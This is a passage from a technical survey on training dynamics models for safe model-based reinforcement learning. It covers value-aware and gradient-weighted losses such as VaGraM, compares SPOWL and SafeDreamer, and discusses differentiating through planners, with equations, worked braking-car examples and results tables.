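Errors in predicted cost therefore help train the encoder and the dynamics network. But SPOWL, like MuZero, lacks the guarantee that comes from matching every policy in every state. Its multiplier also depends on predicted cost values instead of real episode costs, so it cannot adjust for a hazard that the model misses completely.

SafeDreamer (Huang et al.) adds a cost predictor to a world model that reconstructs its observations. The model's loss gives equal weight to the prediction terms for the observation, the reward and the immediate cost, although a 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the cost is a single number. The cost value function is trained separately on imagined trajectories, and its errors do not change the model. On tasks with sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer omits the cost predictor and calculates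 the cost from the reconstructed readings, so accurate costs depend on accurate reconstruction.

Both systems greatly reduced cost compared with the versions that ignore it. In a car-racing game that assigned a cost to every step in which a wheel skidded, average cost was 580 for DreamerV3 and 0.04 for SafeDreamer, while reward fell only from 775 to 763. On a racetrack with barriers, cost fell from 56.4 to 0.43 and reward from 32.2 to 25.3.

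Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2 and SafeDreamer on seven simulated robot tasks after 5 million steps. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 |
| Point robot, push a box | 18.7, 1.8 | 20.8, 34.2 | 12.5, 7.3 |
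| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Car robot, reach goals | 31.3, 1.0 | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 |
| Dog-like robot, reach goals | 19.0, 0.3 | 27.9, 72.6 | 1.1, 0 |
| Ant-like robot, reach goals | 38.9, 2.0 | 61.0, 70.9 | 0.2, 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task, while SafeDreamer had the lower constraint cost on five. Some of those low costs came from robots that had learned to do very little. On the ant task, SafeDreamer could not begin collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the robot's episodes can end sooner.

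The comparison also used sensor readings, whereas most of SafeDreamer's published results use images. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested SafeDreamer's planning version on images and reported a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 on the first task in the table. So the difference between SPOWL's and SafeDreamer's results may be due as much to the setup as to their models.

### Missing evidence on cost-aware training

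Comparing TD-MPC2 with SPOWL, or DreamerV3 with SafeDreamer, cannot show how much the cost terms in the model's training contribute, because the second method in each pair adds cost predictions, a policy trained to avoid cost and, in some versions, a planner that rejects high-cost plans. An accurate cost model would not improve a planner that didn't use its predictions.

Ablations, which remove or alter one part of a system, come closer to testing this. Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL so that the model also had to reconstruct its observations. Safety did not improve, and reward fell significantly. When Huang and colleagues removed SafeDreamer's reconstruction loss, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall.

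The two results are compatible. SPOWL receives distances to nearby objects from its sensors, and its cost-value targets can reflect a hazard many steps ahead. Without reconstruction, SafeDreamer has to learn about hazards mostly from the immediate cost, which is zero on most steps. This explanation is plausible, but neither ablation tested it.

Because unsafe interactions are rare, Huang and colleagues also varied their weight in the cost loss. They found that a higher weight might help reduce the cost on two navigation tasks, and they recommend tuning it for each environment. Of these tests, this is the closest to an experiment on cost-aware model training. But the loss trains the cost predictor and the latent state together, so the benefit could come entirely from a better predictor, with no change in the latent state.

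Other ablations altered the cost estimates or the policy. Latyshev and colleagues compared ways of combining the estimates from SPOWL's several cost-value networks into a training target. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, taking the highest made the solutions worse, and the average worked best. Cao and colleagues, whose system also adds a cost predictor to a reconstructing model, removed parts of the policy's training and also varied the ratio of safe to unsafe recordings. Policies trained on mostly safe data took too many risks, and those trained on mostly unsafe data were too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to poor cost predictions, but changing the ratio affected every component that learned from the data.

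A direct test would be to train the same system twice on the same data, with identical cost predictors, planners and policy updates. Errors in predicted cost and cost value would adjust the encoder and dynamics network in one version, but only the predictors in the other. Any difference in real cost would then come from cost-aware model training. None of the three papers reports this comparison.

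## Value-aware and gradient-weighted training losses

Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for planning, but finding such a model from recorded data also requires a training loss. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed one in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), three years before the first value-equivalence paper. They argued that estimating a generative model by log-likelihood is overkill because it ignores the structure of the decision problem and the algorithm that will use the model.

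Their method, value-aware model learning, scores a model by the error it causes in expected value. The program doesn't know the value function while it is still learning the model, so the loss assumes the worst function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ that the planner might use:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\sup_{V\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\theta}[V(s')]\,\big|^2\Big].$$

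The choice of function class determines how strict the value-aware loss is. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the class contains only constant functions, so every model has zero loss, however bad its predictions. At the strict end, *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the Wasserstein metric when the class contains every function whose slope is at most 1. The metric is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

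Suppose the car's brakes sometimes respond late, so that its next speed is equally likely to be 19.2 or 20 metres per second, and a model always predicts 19.6. If the class contains only straight-line functions of speed, the model has no error. If it contains every function with a slope no steeper than 1, the error is 0.4, because both possible speeds are 0.4 metres per second from the prediction.

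The worst-case form could protect constraint cost even when the cost value function isn't known in advance, as long as that function belongs to the class, but the value function for a crash cost often falls outside it. With 24.5 metres left, the cost value jumps from 0 to 1 at about 19.8 metres per second, which exceeds any fixed limit on slope. The model predicts a crash probability of 0 when the true probability is 0.5, and a Wasserstein error of 0.4 does not rule out that mistake.

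### Fitting the model to the current value estimate

Searching for the worst function is difficult when the class consists of neural networks, and it prepares the model for value functions that the planner may never use. Farahmand's iterative version drops the search. Value iteration builds its estimate through a sequence $V_0, V_1, V_2, \dots$, computing each function from the one before by a Bellman update. To compute $V_{k+1}$ correctly, the model only has to average $V_k$ correctly. Each round therefore fits the model to the current estimate,

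$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(V_k(s_i') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V_k(s')]\Big)^2,$$

then uses the model to compute the next estimate, and repeats.

Farahmand proved that for a fixed, bounded value function, the squared error in expected value has two parts: the smallest error that any model in the class can achieve, and a term that shrinks with the number of recordings $N$, at a rate between $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/N$. A misspecified model class therefore adds to this error only through mistakes that change the expected value. But the proof requires a convex class of models, which neural networks generally do not form, and it bounds only the average error over the recorded states.

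The method gave disappointing results with neural networks. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) identifies two reasons. One is that the loss compares values rather than states, so a prediction far from the true next state incurs no loss if its value happens to match. For example, a model of a car might place the car 200 metres beyond a wall. The value network has never trained on such a state, so its output there is arbitrary and could equal the value of the true next state.

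The other difficulty appears when the value estimate changes. The old prediction no longer has a matching value, so the model has to find a new solution on a loss surface with many separate minima. It may get stuck or drift further away.

Voelcker and colleagues observed this on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. They trained models against a series of value functions saved from a separate agent. Linear models remained stable, and the value-aware loss gave them the lowest error in predicted value. A network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons fitted the first value function but diverged rapidly when the value function changed. Its solution lay outside the states the pendulum could reach.

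### Deriving VaGraM

Voelcker and colleagues designed a loss, VaGraM, that keeps predictions near the recorded next state. Let $s'$ be that state and $\hat s$ the prediction of a deterministic model. If the two are close, a straight-line approximation gives

$$V(\hat s) \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s - s').$$

The error in value is then $\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s - s')$. The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how fast the value changes with each state variable, and the program now evaluates it only at states the value network has trained on.

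The square of this error is still not a safe loss, because errors in different variables can cancel. Suppose the recorded next state is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and that the value falls by 2 for each extra metre and rises by 1 for each extra metre per second, so the gradient is $(-2, 1)$. The table compares three predictions.

| Predicted next state | Squared error | Squared value error, linearized | VaGraM |
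|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 m, 20 m/s | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 m, 20.5 m/s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 m, 40 m/s | 500 | 0 | 800 |

The last prediction is absurd, but its two errors cancel, and so do those of any prediction on the same line. VaGraM removes the cancellation by squaring each variable's contribution before adding. For $k$ state variables, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(\hat s_j - s_j')\Big)^2 \le\; k\sum_{j=1}^k \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\Big)^2(\hat s_j - s_j')^2.$$

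The factor $k$ is constant, so training minimizes the sum, which is squared error with a separate weight for every variable in every recording. In the example, distance has a weight of 4 and speed a weight of 1. The loss now penalizes some combinations of errors that would not have harmed the planner, but for each recording its only minimum is the recorded next state.

That minimum disappears for any variable whose gradient is exactly zero, because errors in that variable then don't affect the loss at that point. Voelcker and colleagues note that this rarely happened at more than a few points.

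### Small models and distracting variables

A network that can fit the dynamics closely will reach nearly the same solution under VaGraM as under squared error. The weights matter when some error is unavoidable. Voelcker and colleagues tested this by changing only the model's loss in MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on transitions generated by the model. They used the Hopper task, which simulates a one-legged robot, and ran each setting 16 times.

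The two losses performed alike with MBPO's usual networks, which have four hidden layers of 200 neurons. When the networks were reduced to two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the robot could not stay upright even briefly with the likelihood-trained model, while VaGraM performed almost as well as before.

Another test added variables that followed their own complicated dynamics and had no effect on the robot. Adding five made little difference. With 15, VaGraM earned significantly more reward than likelihood training. With 20, neither method could stabilize the robot consistently, because the value network had too little data to learn which variables mattered. Value-based weighting therefore depends on an accurate value estimate.

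Similar weights had made learned models worse in the grid world of Wang, Fan and Huang, but the planner there ran its models forward for many steps. MBPO typically uses short rollouts that start from recorded states, which may explain part of the difference. None of the Hopper tests had a constraint, and VaGraM's weights came from reward alone. If a variable affects only the crash cost, such as tyre temperature, VaGraM gives it a weight near zero, as it would a distracting variable.

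### Weighting by influence on the policy

Some algorithms improve a policy directly, by estimating how its expected return changes with its parameters $\phi$. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, derived a model loss for this case. Their algorithm uses real trajectories for the states and actions, and the model only to estimate how much return follows each action. They bounded the resulting error in the policy gradient, then chose weights for the log-likelihood that minimize the bound:

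$$\omega_t = \gamma^t\; \rho_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} \big\lVert \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_l\mid s_l)\big\rVert.$$

The discount $\gamma^t$ gives later steps less weight. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares how likely the actions so far are under the current policy and under the policy that collected the data. The sum measures how much the policy's decisions up to that step could have been changed.

Suppose a car always coasts until it is 40 metres from the wall, chooses at random between early and late braking, and then follows a fixed routine. Transitions before the choice have zero weight. Every transition after it, including the stop, has positive weight, even though the policy makes no further choices. Unlike weighting by reward, this scheme does not neglect the braking decision.

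To test gradient weighting, D'Oro and colleagues built a five-by-five grid in which the agent's moves had opposite effects in the two halves. Their model saw the action but not the agent's position, so it could predict correctly in only one half. The policy was already fixed in the lower half, so the weights directed training toward the upper half, where the policy could still improve. The algorithm outperformed likelihood training and two model-free methods at every dataset size tested.

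It also did best on a simulated swimmer and on a minigolf task, where the penalty was 100 points for overshooting the hole and 1 point for each extra stroke. In minigolf, the final policy reached the hole most of the time. The overshooting penalty resembles a safety cost, but the results include only average return.

Unusually for a decision-aware loss, the weight does not include the reward. The bound depends on reward only through the largest possible one-step reward, so the same derivation bounds the error in the gradient of constraint cost if the largest one-step cost is used instead. One set of weights therefore serves both objectives and does not change with the Lagrange multiplier. However, an accurate gradient only gives the direction in which to change the policy and does not show whether the policy's cost is within budget.

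The ratio $\rho_t$ can also make the weights vary widely. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten successive actions, the ratio reaches 1,024, and a few trajectories dominate the loss. D'Oro and colleagues suggest stopping policy updates when the effective sample size becomes too small.

### Forecasts weighted by the planner's reaction

The most direct evidence on safety comes from driving. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weighted each pedestrian's forecast by how much it could change what the car does. For pedestrian $n$, the method works as follows:

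1. Give the planner everyone's recorded path and note its command $u$.
2. Replace that pedestrian's path with one sampled from the forecaster, leaving the others unchanged, and note the new command $\hat u_n$.
3. Repeat for $K = 10$ samples and use the largest change, $w_n = \max_k \lVert u - \hat u_n^k\rVert_1$, as the weight on the pedestrian's log-likelihood.

A pedestrian behind the car has a weight of zero if no sampled path changes the command. The planner can contain any rules because the method runs it without differentiating it.

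McAllister and colleagues tested the forecasts in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to travel 200 metres past pedestrians, who crossed the road more often in the test than in training. The table shows results from 100 episodes per method.

| Training loss | Collisions | Displacement error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 11 | 2.09 m | 10.0 m/s |
| Weighted by largest change in command | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.5 m/s |
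| Weighted by average change in command | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Weighted by gradient of the command | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Error in the command only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.5 m/s |
| Perfect forecaster | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.5 m/s |

Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1 while displacement error rose slightly. The reduction is too large to be a likely accident of 100 episodes, though it comes from one scenario and from the best of several weightings. A single collision is also compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. (The perfect forecaster still had two collisions because the planner saw only five sampled paths per pedestrian.)

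Training only on the error in the command, without a likelihood term, led to the most collisions. A wrong forecast can produce the right command by coincidence, just as a wrong state can have the right value.

The weights also change the predicted probabilities. A recorded crossing nearly always gets full weight, because the pedestrian stays on the pavement in at least one of the ten samples. A recording in which the pedestrian stayed on the pavement gets weight only if the pedestrian crosses in at least one sample. If one pedestrian in 100 really crosses and every change of command is equally large, the predicted probability of crossing settles at about 3.4%. As with rebalanced data, this makes the planner more cautious, and it may account for some of the lower speed.

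### Adding the cost gradient

VaGraM extends naturally to a constraint, since it can take weights from any differentiable value function. With $V_r$ for the reward value and $V_c$ for the cost value, the obvious choice is the combined value $V_r - \lambda V_c$. An agent that trained on the reward $r - \lambda c$ would use it automatically. For one state variable with gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$, the weight is

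$$(g_r - \lambda g_c)^2 = g_r^2 + \lambda^2 g_c^2 - 2\lambda\, g_r g_c.$$

The last term can cancel the other two. Suppose grip varies, so crash risk changes gradually with the car's state. As before, $V_r$ changes by −2 per metre of distance and by +1 per metre per second of speed. For the same changes, the crash probability changes by −0.008 and +0.02, and the multiplier is 50. The combined gradient for speed is $1 - 50 \times 0.02 = 0$, so errors in predicted speed don't affect the loss.

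The loss then does not penalize a model that overestimates how well the brakes work and predicts a speed 0.5 metres per second too low. The model underestimates the reward value by 0.5 and the crash probability by 0.01, which is ten times the car's budget of 0.001, but the two errors cancel exactly in the combined value.

This cancellation happens where the policy balances reward against risk. Over one short time step, braking changes the car's next speed but hardly affects its next position. If the best action for the combined score lies between coasting and full braking, braking slightly harder or softer cannot improve that score. The gradient of the combined value with respect to the next speed must then be zero there (on average, if the dynamics are noisy). The combined gradient therefore does not reveal the first-order violation that a small error causes at a binding constraint.

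The remedy is to square the gradients separately and then add them:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \left[\left(\frac{1}{\tau_r}\frac{\partial V_r}{\partial s_j}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{\tau_c}\frac{\partial V_c}{\partial s_j}\right)^2\right](\hat s_{ij} - s'_{ij})^2.$$

The weight is zero only if the variable affects neither reward nor cost. The constants $\tau_r$ and $\tau_c$ put reward and cost effects on a common scale. Setting $\tau_r = 1$ and $\tau_c = 1/\lambda$ scales cost relative to reward as the Lagrangian does, but removes the cost weights when the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero, as it often is at the start of training. A designer can instead set each constant to the tolerable error in the corresponding value, such as 1 point of reward and 0.001 of crash probability.

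| Weights from | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward value only | 4 | 1 |
| Combined value, multiplier 50 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Separate squares, cost scaled by 50 | 4.16 | 2 |
| Separate squares, scaled by tolerance | 68 | 401 |

Distance matters four times as much as speed when only reward is considered, but adding a strict tolerance on crashes makes speed matter about six times as much as distance. These ratios are derived here rather than taken from a published result, and nobody appears to have tested whether this weighting reduces violations.

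An indicator cost makes the weights harder to use, because its value is flat almost everywhere. Suppose again that the real stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. At the boundary, the crash probability changes by 4 per metre. At the 31-centimetre margin that limits crashes to one in a thousand, it changes by only 0.034 per metre, so the squared weight is about 14,000 times smaller. A metre from the boundary, the weight is effectively zero. The loss therefore barely penalises model errors at the margin the policy should keep, and effectively doesn't penalise them further back, where the approach begins.

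It helps to measure the effect of a larger change instead of the local slope. If the program shifts the distance by a metre in each direction at the 31-centimetre margin, the crash probability goes from almost 1 to almost 0, an average slope of about 0.5 per metre. The shift should be about as large as the model's plausible errors. McAllister and colleagues gave a similar reason for comparing whole sampled paths, since a local gradient can be a poor measure of relevance when it is noisy or changes sharply. Another option is a graded cost, such as the depth of intrusion into a safety zone.

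If the cost value network has never been trained on a crash and outputs zero everywhere, its gradient is also zero, so no choice of slope helps. Adding a small constant to every weight at least preserves an ordinary prediction loss.

A brief search found no published dynamics loss weighted by cost gradients. The closest is the SPOWL system of Latyshev and colleagues, which uses separate error terms for reward values and cost values so that an error in one cannot cancel an error in the other. Other safe model-based methods leave the model's loss unchanged and compensate for its errors afterwards. Liu and colleagues fit their dynamics networks with plain mean squared error. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, shorten imagined rollouts where an ensemble of models disagrees. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based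 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an adjustable penalty to the predicted cost to allow for model error. These methods can make a policy more cautious where predictions are poor, but they do not train the model to improve those predictions.

### Losses that reward a model for hiding randomness

When the model is stochastic, minimizing the usual sampled versions of value-aware losses, including MuZero's, can also fail to produce a correct model even if the model class contains one. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, where they describe such losses as not calibrated.

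The iterative loss compares a recorded value with the model's expected value. Programs often estimate that expectation from a single draw $\hat s$, and the average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s) - V(s'))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat s)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[V(\hat s)] + \operatorname{Var}[V(s')].$$

The first term is the error that training should reduce. The middle term is the variance of the model's own predictions, which training can lower by making them less random. The last term does not depend on the model.

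The same algebra applies to a cost value. Suppose late braking leads to an unavoidable crash (cost value 1) in 1% of cases and to a safe state (cost value 0) otherwise. A model with the correct crash probability has an average loss of 0.0198, while one that never predicts a crash has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore removes the crash from the model's predictions, even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true dynamics.

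The correction is to draw several samples from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. In the example, this lowers the correct model's loss to 0.0099 and leaves the other at 0.01, so the correct model wins narrowly. With $K$ samples, averaging them already divides the unwanted variance by $K$, and the amount to subtract is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(V(\hat s_i) - \bar V\big)^2,$$

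where $\bar V$ is the average of the sampled values. The published formula divides by $K$ instead of $K(K-1)$. The two agree for two samples, but for more than two the published version subtracts too much and favours models that are too random.

MuZero's loss also causes a problem for the value function, which it trains along with the model. It pushes the value of a state drawn from the model toward the value of the state that actually occurred, even when the two states differ. In the braking example, even a perfect model draws the doomed or the safe state independently of which one was recorded. The loss is therefore smallest when both states have a cost value of 0.01, so a planner could no longer tell them apart. Subtracting the variance corrects the average but not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value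 function with an ordinary value update, based on real or imagined transitions.

MuZero and most of its successors use deterministic models, which avoid both problems. The 2025 paper also proves that, under continuity conditions, there is a deterministic model that gives the correct expected value even in a random environment. For example, if two equally likely outcomes have values of 0 and 1, a state in between has a value of 0.5, and the model can predict that state.

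The proof covers only one value function. With a separate cost, the predicted state must have both the right reward value and the right cost value, and such a state may not exist. In the three-outcome example of late braking, the true averages are 1 for reward and 0.5 for cost. Stopping near the wall matches the average reward but has a cost of 0. A latent model may avoid this problem if its compressed space can represent states that no real observation produces. Otherwise, a deterministic model that is adequate for reward may have to be wrong about cost.

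Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems. It reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value except where the environment was almost deterministic. They then trained simulated humanoids and dog-like robots on seven tasks, with 20 random seeds. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks.

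The same experiments change the earlier conclusion about the iterative loss. With a latent model, it trained stably and performed at least as well as the MuZero-style loss. On the humanoid tasks, it achieved very little without an additional loss for predicting the next compressed state. SPOWL's loss contains a similar term. The value-aware methods that work best therefore keep some ordinary prediction in training, which also gives the model something to learn before the value estimates become useful.

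### World models for language agents

An agent that acts through text can use a language model as its world model to predict the message that will follow a command. Such a model is stochastic when it generates by sampling, so the calibration problem would apply to it. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train their world model on the ordinary loss for predicting the next observation and bring in value afterwards, with a separate value network that evaluates the model's predictions.

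At each step, the policy proposes several commands and executes the first. The world model predicts the result of each distinct command, and the value network estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted result. The policy then learns to prefer commands with higher estimates. On household tasks in ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 63.5% with the standard algorithm to 87.5%. On the harder ScienceWorld, it rose from 39.3% to 52.9%.

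A separate test measured how much prediction errors affected success. With the policy held fixed, the agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when it chose among four proposed commands by majority vote, 66.4% when it chose by the value of the predicted result, and 70.4% when it chose by the value of the real result. Better predictions could have added at most about four percentage points. Many of the remaining errors involved things the agent had not yet seen. Predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from earlier ones, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

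The value network was less reliable. It correctly ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of commands with different estimated chances of success, though it did better when it predicted a large difference between them. Gao and colleagues therefore give its comparisons more weight where similar ones have proved reliable. A value-aware training loss would have used the same noisy estimates to train the world model.

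These tasks reward success and have no separate constraint cost. A second value network could score each predicted message for risk, but only if the message mentions the danger. The world model generates the most likely continuation, so it would almost never describe a harmful outcome that follows a command 1% of the time, even if it had learned that probability correctly.

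## Training a model through the controller that uses it

Value-aware losses estimate in advance which prediction errors will harm the controller. An engineer can instead measure the harm, by running the planner with the model, scoring the result and changing the model to improve the score. If $\pi_\theta$ is the controller that the planner produces from a model with parameters $\theta$, training solves

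$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\pi_\theta).$$

When a model is trained through its controller, the objective does not include prediction error, so the model's parameters are tuned as settings of the controller. Joseph and colleagues took this approach when they searched for the model that gave the highest estimated return.

### Trial and error on the real system

The simplest version needs no derivatives. Bansal, Calandra and colleagues (2017), in *Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, fitted linear models in repeated rounds:

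1. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far. This statistical model predicts the penalty for untried parameters and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Pick the parameters with the largest expected improvement over the best penalty so far.
3. Compute a controller from the model with those parameters and run it on the real system.
4. Add the measured penalty to the data.

One test used a system with a single state, $z' = z + u$, and a penalty on the squares of the state and the input. The model was $z' = \theta_1 z + \theta_2 u$, so the true parameters were 1 and 1. After 45 rounds, the search reached 1.69 and 2.45, and the controller achieved the lowest possible penalty. Both pairs of parameters lead the planner to almost the same rule, $u = -0.62z$, so measuring the penalty does not show which pair is correct. But from a state of 1, the learned model predicts a next state of 0.18, while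 the real next state is 0.38. If a safety limit required the next state to be below 0.2, this controller would pass a check against the learned model but violate the limit on the real system.

The benefit depended on whether the model class could represent the true dynamics. No linear model could exactly describe a simulated car that had to steer to a target. After 600 rounds on this task, the search reached a penalty 1.8% above the best, while a linear model refitted by least squares averaged 70.7% above it, with wide variation between runs. On a linear system with two states, least squares recovered the true dynamics in five rounds, while the search's penalty was still 17% above the best after 600. On a real miniature quadrotor, the search took 45 rounds to beat a controller based on a detailed physical model by 12%.

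Bansal and colleagues warn that the search can try parameters that make the real system unstable and becomes impractical beyond roughly 30 to 40 parameters. Some of their tasks had limits on the state, which they enforced by adding 100 to the penalty for each unit of violation. They report only the combined penalty, so readers cannot tell how often the controller broke the limits.

### How the plan changes with the model

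A neural network has far too many parameters for this search, so training needs a gradient. For a planner that chooses one input $u^*$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{dJ}{du}\,\frac{du^*}{d\theta}.$$

The planner finds $u^*$ by numerical search, so there is usually no formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation uses the condition that the solution satisfies. Let $F(u,\theta)$ be the penalty that the model predicts, and let subscripts denote derivatives. At the planner's solution $F_u = 0$, and this must stay true when $\theta$ changes slightly, so

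$$F_{uu}\,du^* + F_{u\theta}\,d\theta = 0, \qquad \frac{du^*}{d\theta} = -\frac{F_{u\theta}}{F_{uu}}.$$

With many inputs, $F_{uu}$ is a matrix, and the division becomes a system of linear equations.

In the earlier example of repeated refitting, the real output was $u^2$, the model predicted $\theta u$, and the penalty was $(1-y)^2 + 0.5u^2$. At $\theta = 1$ the planner chooses an input of 0.667, and the formula gives $du^*/d\theta = -0.22$. The penalty on the real system changes by −0.81 per unit of input there. The product is +0.18, so training lowers $\theta$. It stops at $\theta = 0.707$, where the planner chooses an input of 0.707. The best input is 0.866, but no value of $\theta$ makes this planner choose it. Training through a planner can therefore find only controllers that the planner and model class can produce.

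*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos et al., 2018) applies implicit differentiation to model predictive control with nonlinear dynamics. Its solver repeatedly approximates the dynamics as linear and the penalty as quadratic until the plan stops changing. Computing the derivative then takes one more linear-quadratic solve, regardless of how many iterations the solver needed. With neural-network dynamics, the solver often fails to converge, and the derivative is then usually wrong.

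"Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control" trained dynamics models so that a planner using them would copy an expert's actions. In one test, the model class contained the true linear dynamics, but only four of eight random starts recovered them. The other four got stuck in local minima far from the true dynamics. In a second test, the expert controlled a pendulum with damping and wind, which the model class left out. A model fitted in the ordinary way predicted the next state slightly better, but the model trained through the planner imitated the expert better.

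In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) trained probabilistic forecasting models through the decisions based on their forecasts. On scheduling electricity generation, their method improved performance by 38.6% over a highly optimized real-world algorithm. It also outperformed likelihood training except in the rare case where the likelihood model matched the true distribution perfectly.

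### Differentiating a value function

Some agents act on a learned value function instead of planning a sequence of inputs. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $B_\theta$ the Bellman operator that computes it in the model. The agent's values satisfy $Q = B_\theta Q$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial B_\theta}{\partial Q}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial B_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

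In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin and colleagues propose optimal model design, which trains a model through the controller that uses it. They replace the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation so that the derivatives exist, then differentiate real return through the policy and $Q$ back to the model. In a small problem with random transitions, their method learned a deterministic model with the same optimal values. Some of their models had a lower likelihood than a random model but were still useful for learning values.

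Nikishin and colleagues also prove that if the model's Bellman update of its own values is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere, its optimal values are wrong by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The corresponding bound for a likelihood model contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ because it is stated in terms of error in the transition probabilities. That error can cause an update error proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this for $\epsilon$ gives the likelihood bound. The method's advantage over likelihood training therefore depends on making $\epsilon$ small in every state, including rare ones. The method also optimizes only return, so it ignores constraint cost, as other reward-equivalent models do.

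### Learning the loss instead of the model

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMet*, keep the model closer to a forecast by using the task to train the prediction loss. The model minimizes a weighted squared error,

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(f_\theta(x)-y)^\top \Lambda_\phi(x)\,(f_\theta(x)-y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the recorded outcome and $\Lambda_\phi(x)$ a learned matrix of weights. An outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the task loss of the fitted model. Implicit differentiation shows how the fit responds:

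$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

VaGraM calculates similar weights from the value gradient, whereas this method learns them from the task.

Suppose the car's recordings are labeled by road surface, but the model still has only one braking constant for both surfaces. As before, giving the icy recordings extra weight moves that constant from 7.96 toward 4, but never below it. Training directly through the planner could lower it to 3.9 to allow for brakes that respond late, even though that value is wrong for both surfaces. If the recordings don't identify ice, the icy ones can't be given extra weight, but direct training can still lower the constant after crashes.

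The method was tested on choosing investments, allocating budgets and balancing a pole with distracting variables present. None of these tasks tests a separate limit on safety cost. The weights can also fall to zero for some errors, and training then doesn't constrain the model's predictions in those directions.

### When a constraint blocks the gradient

Suppose the plan must satisfy $g(u,\theta) \le 0$, where $g$ might be the predicted distance by which the car overruns its stopping point. With a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ for this constraint, the solution satisfies $F_u + \mu g_u = 0$ and $\mu g = 0$. Differentiating both conditions gives

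$$\begin{bmatrix} F_{uu}+\mu g_{uu} & g_u \\ \mu g_u & g \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} du \\ d\mu \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} F_{u\theta}+\mu g_{u\theta} \\ \mu g_\theta \end{bmatrix} d\theta.$$

*Imperative MPC* (2025) uses a system of this form to train an attitude controller for drones. The second row determines what the constraint contributes:

| Constraint in the plan | Values | Effect of a small model change |
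|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $g<0$, $\mu=0$ | None through this constraint |
| Binding | $g=0$, $\mu>0$ | The plan moves with the predicted limit |
| Just switching on | $g=0$, $\mu=0$ | No unique derivative |

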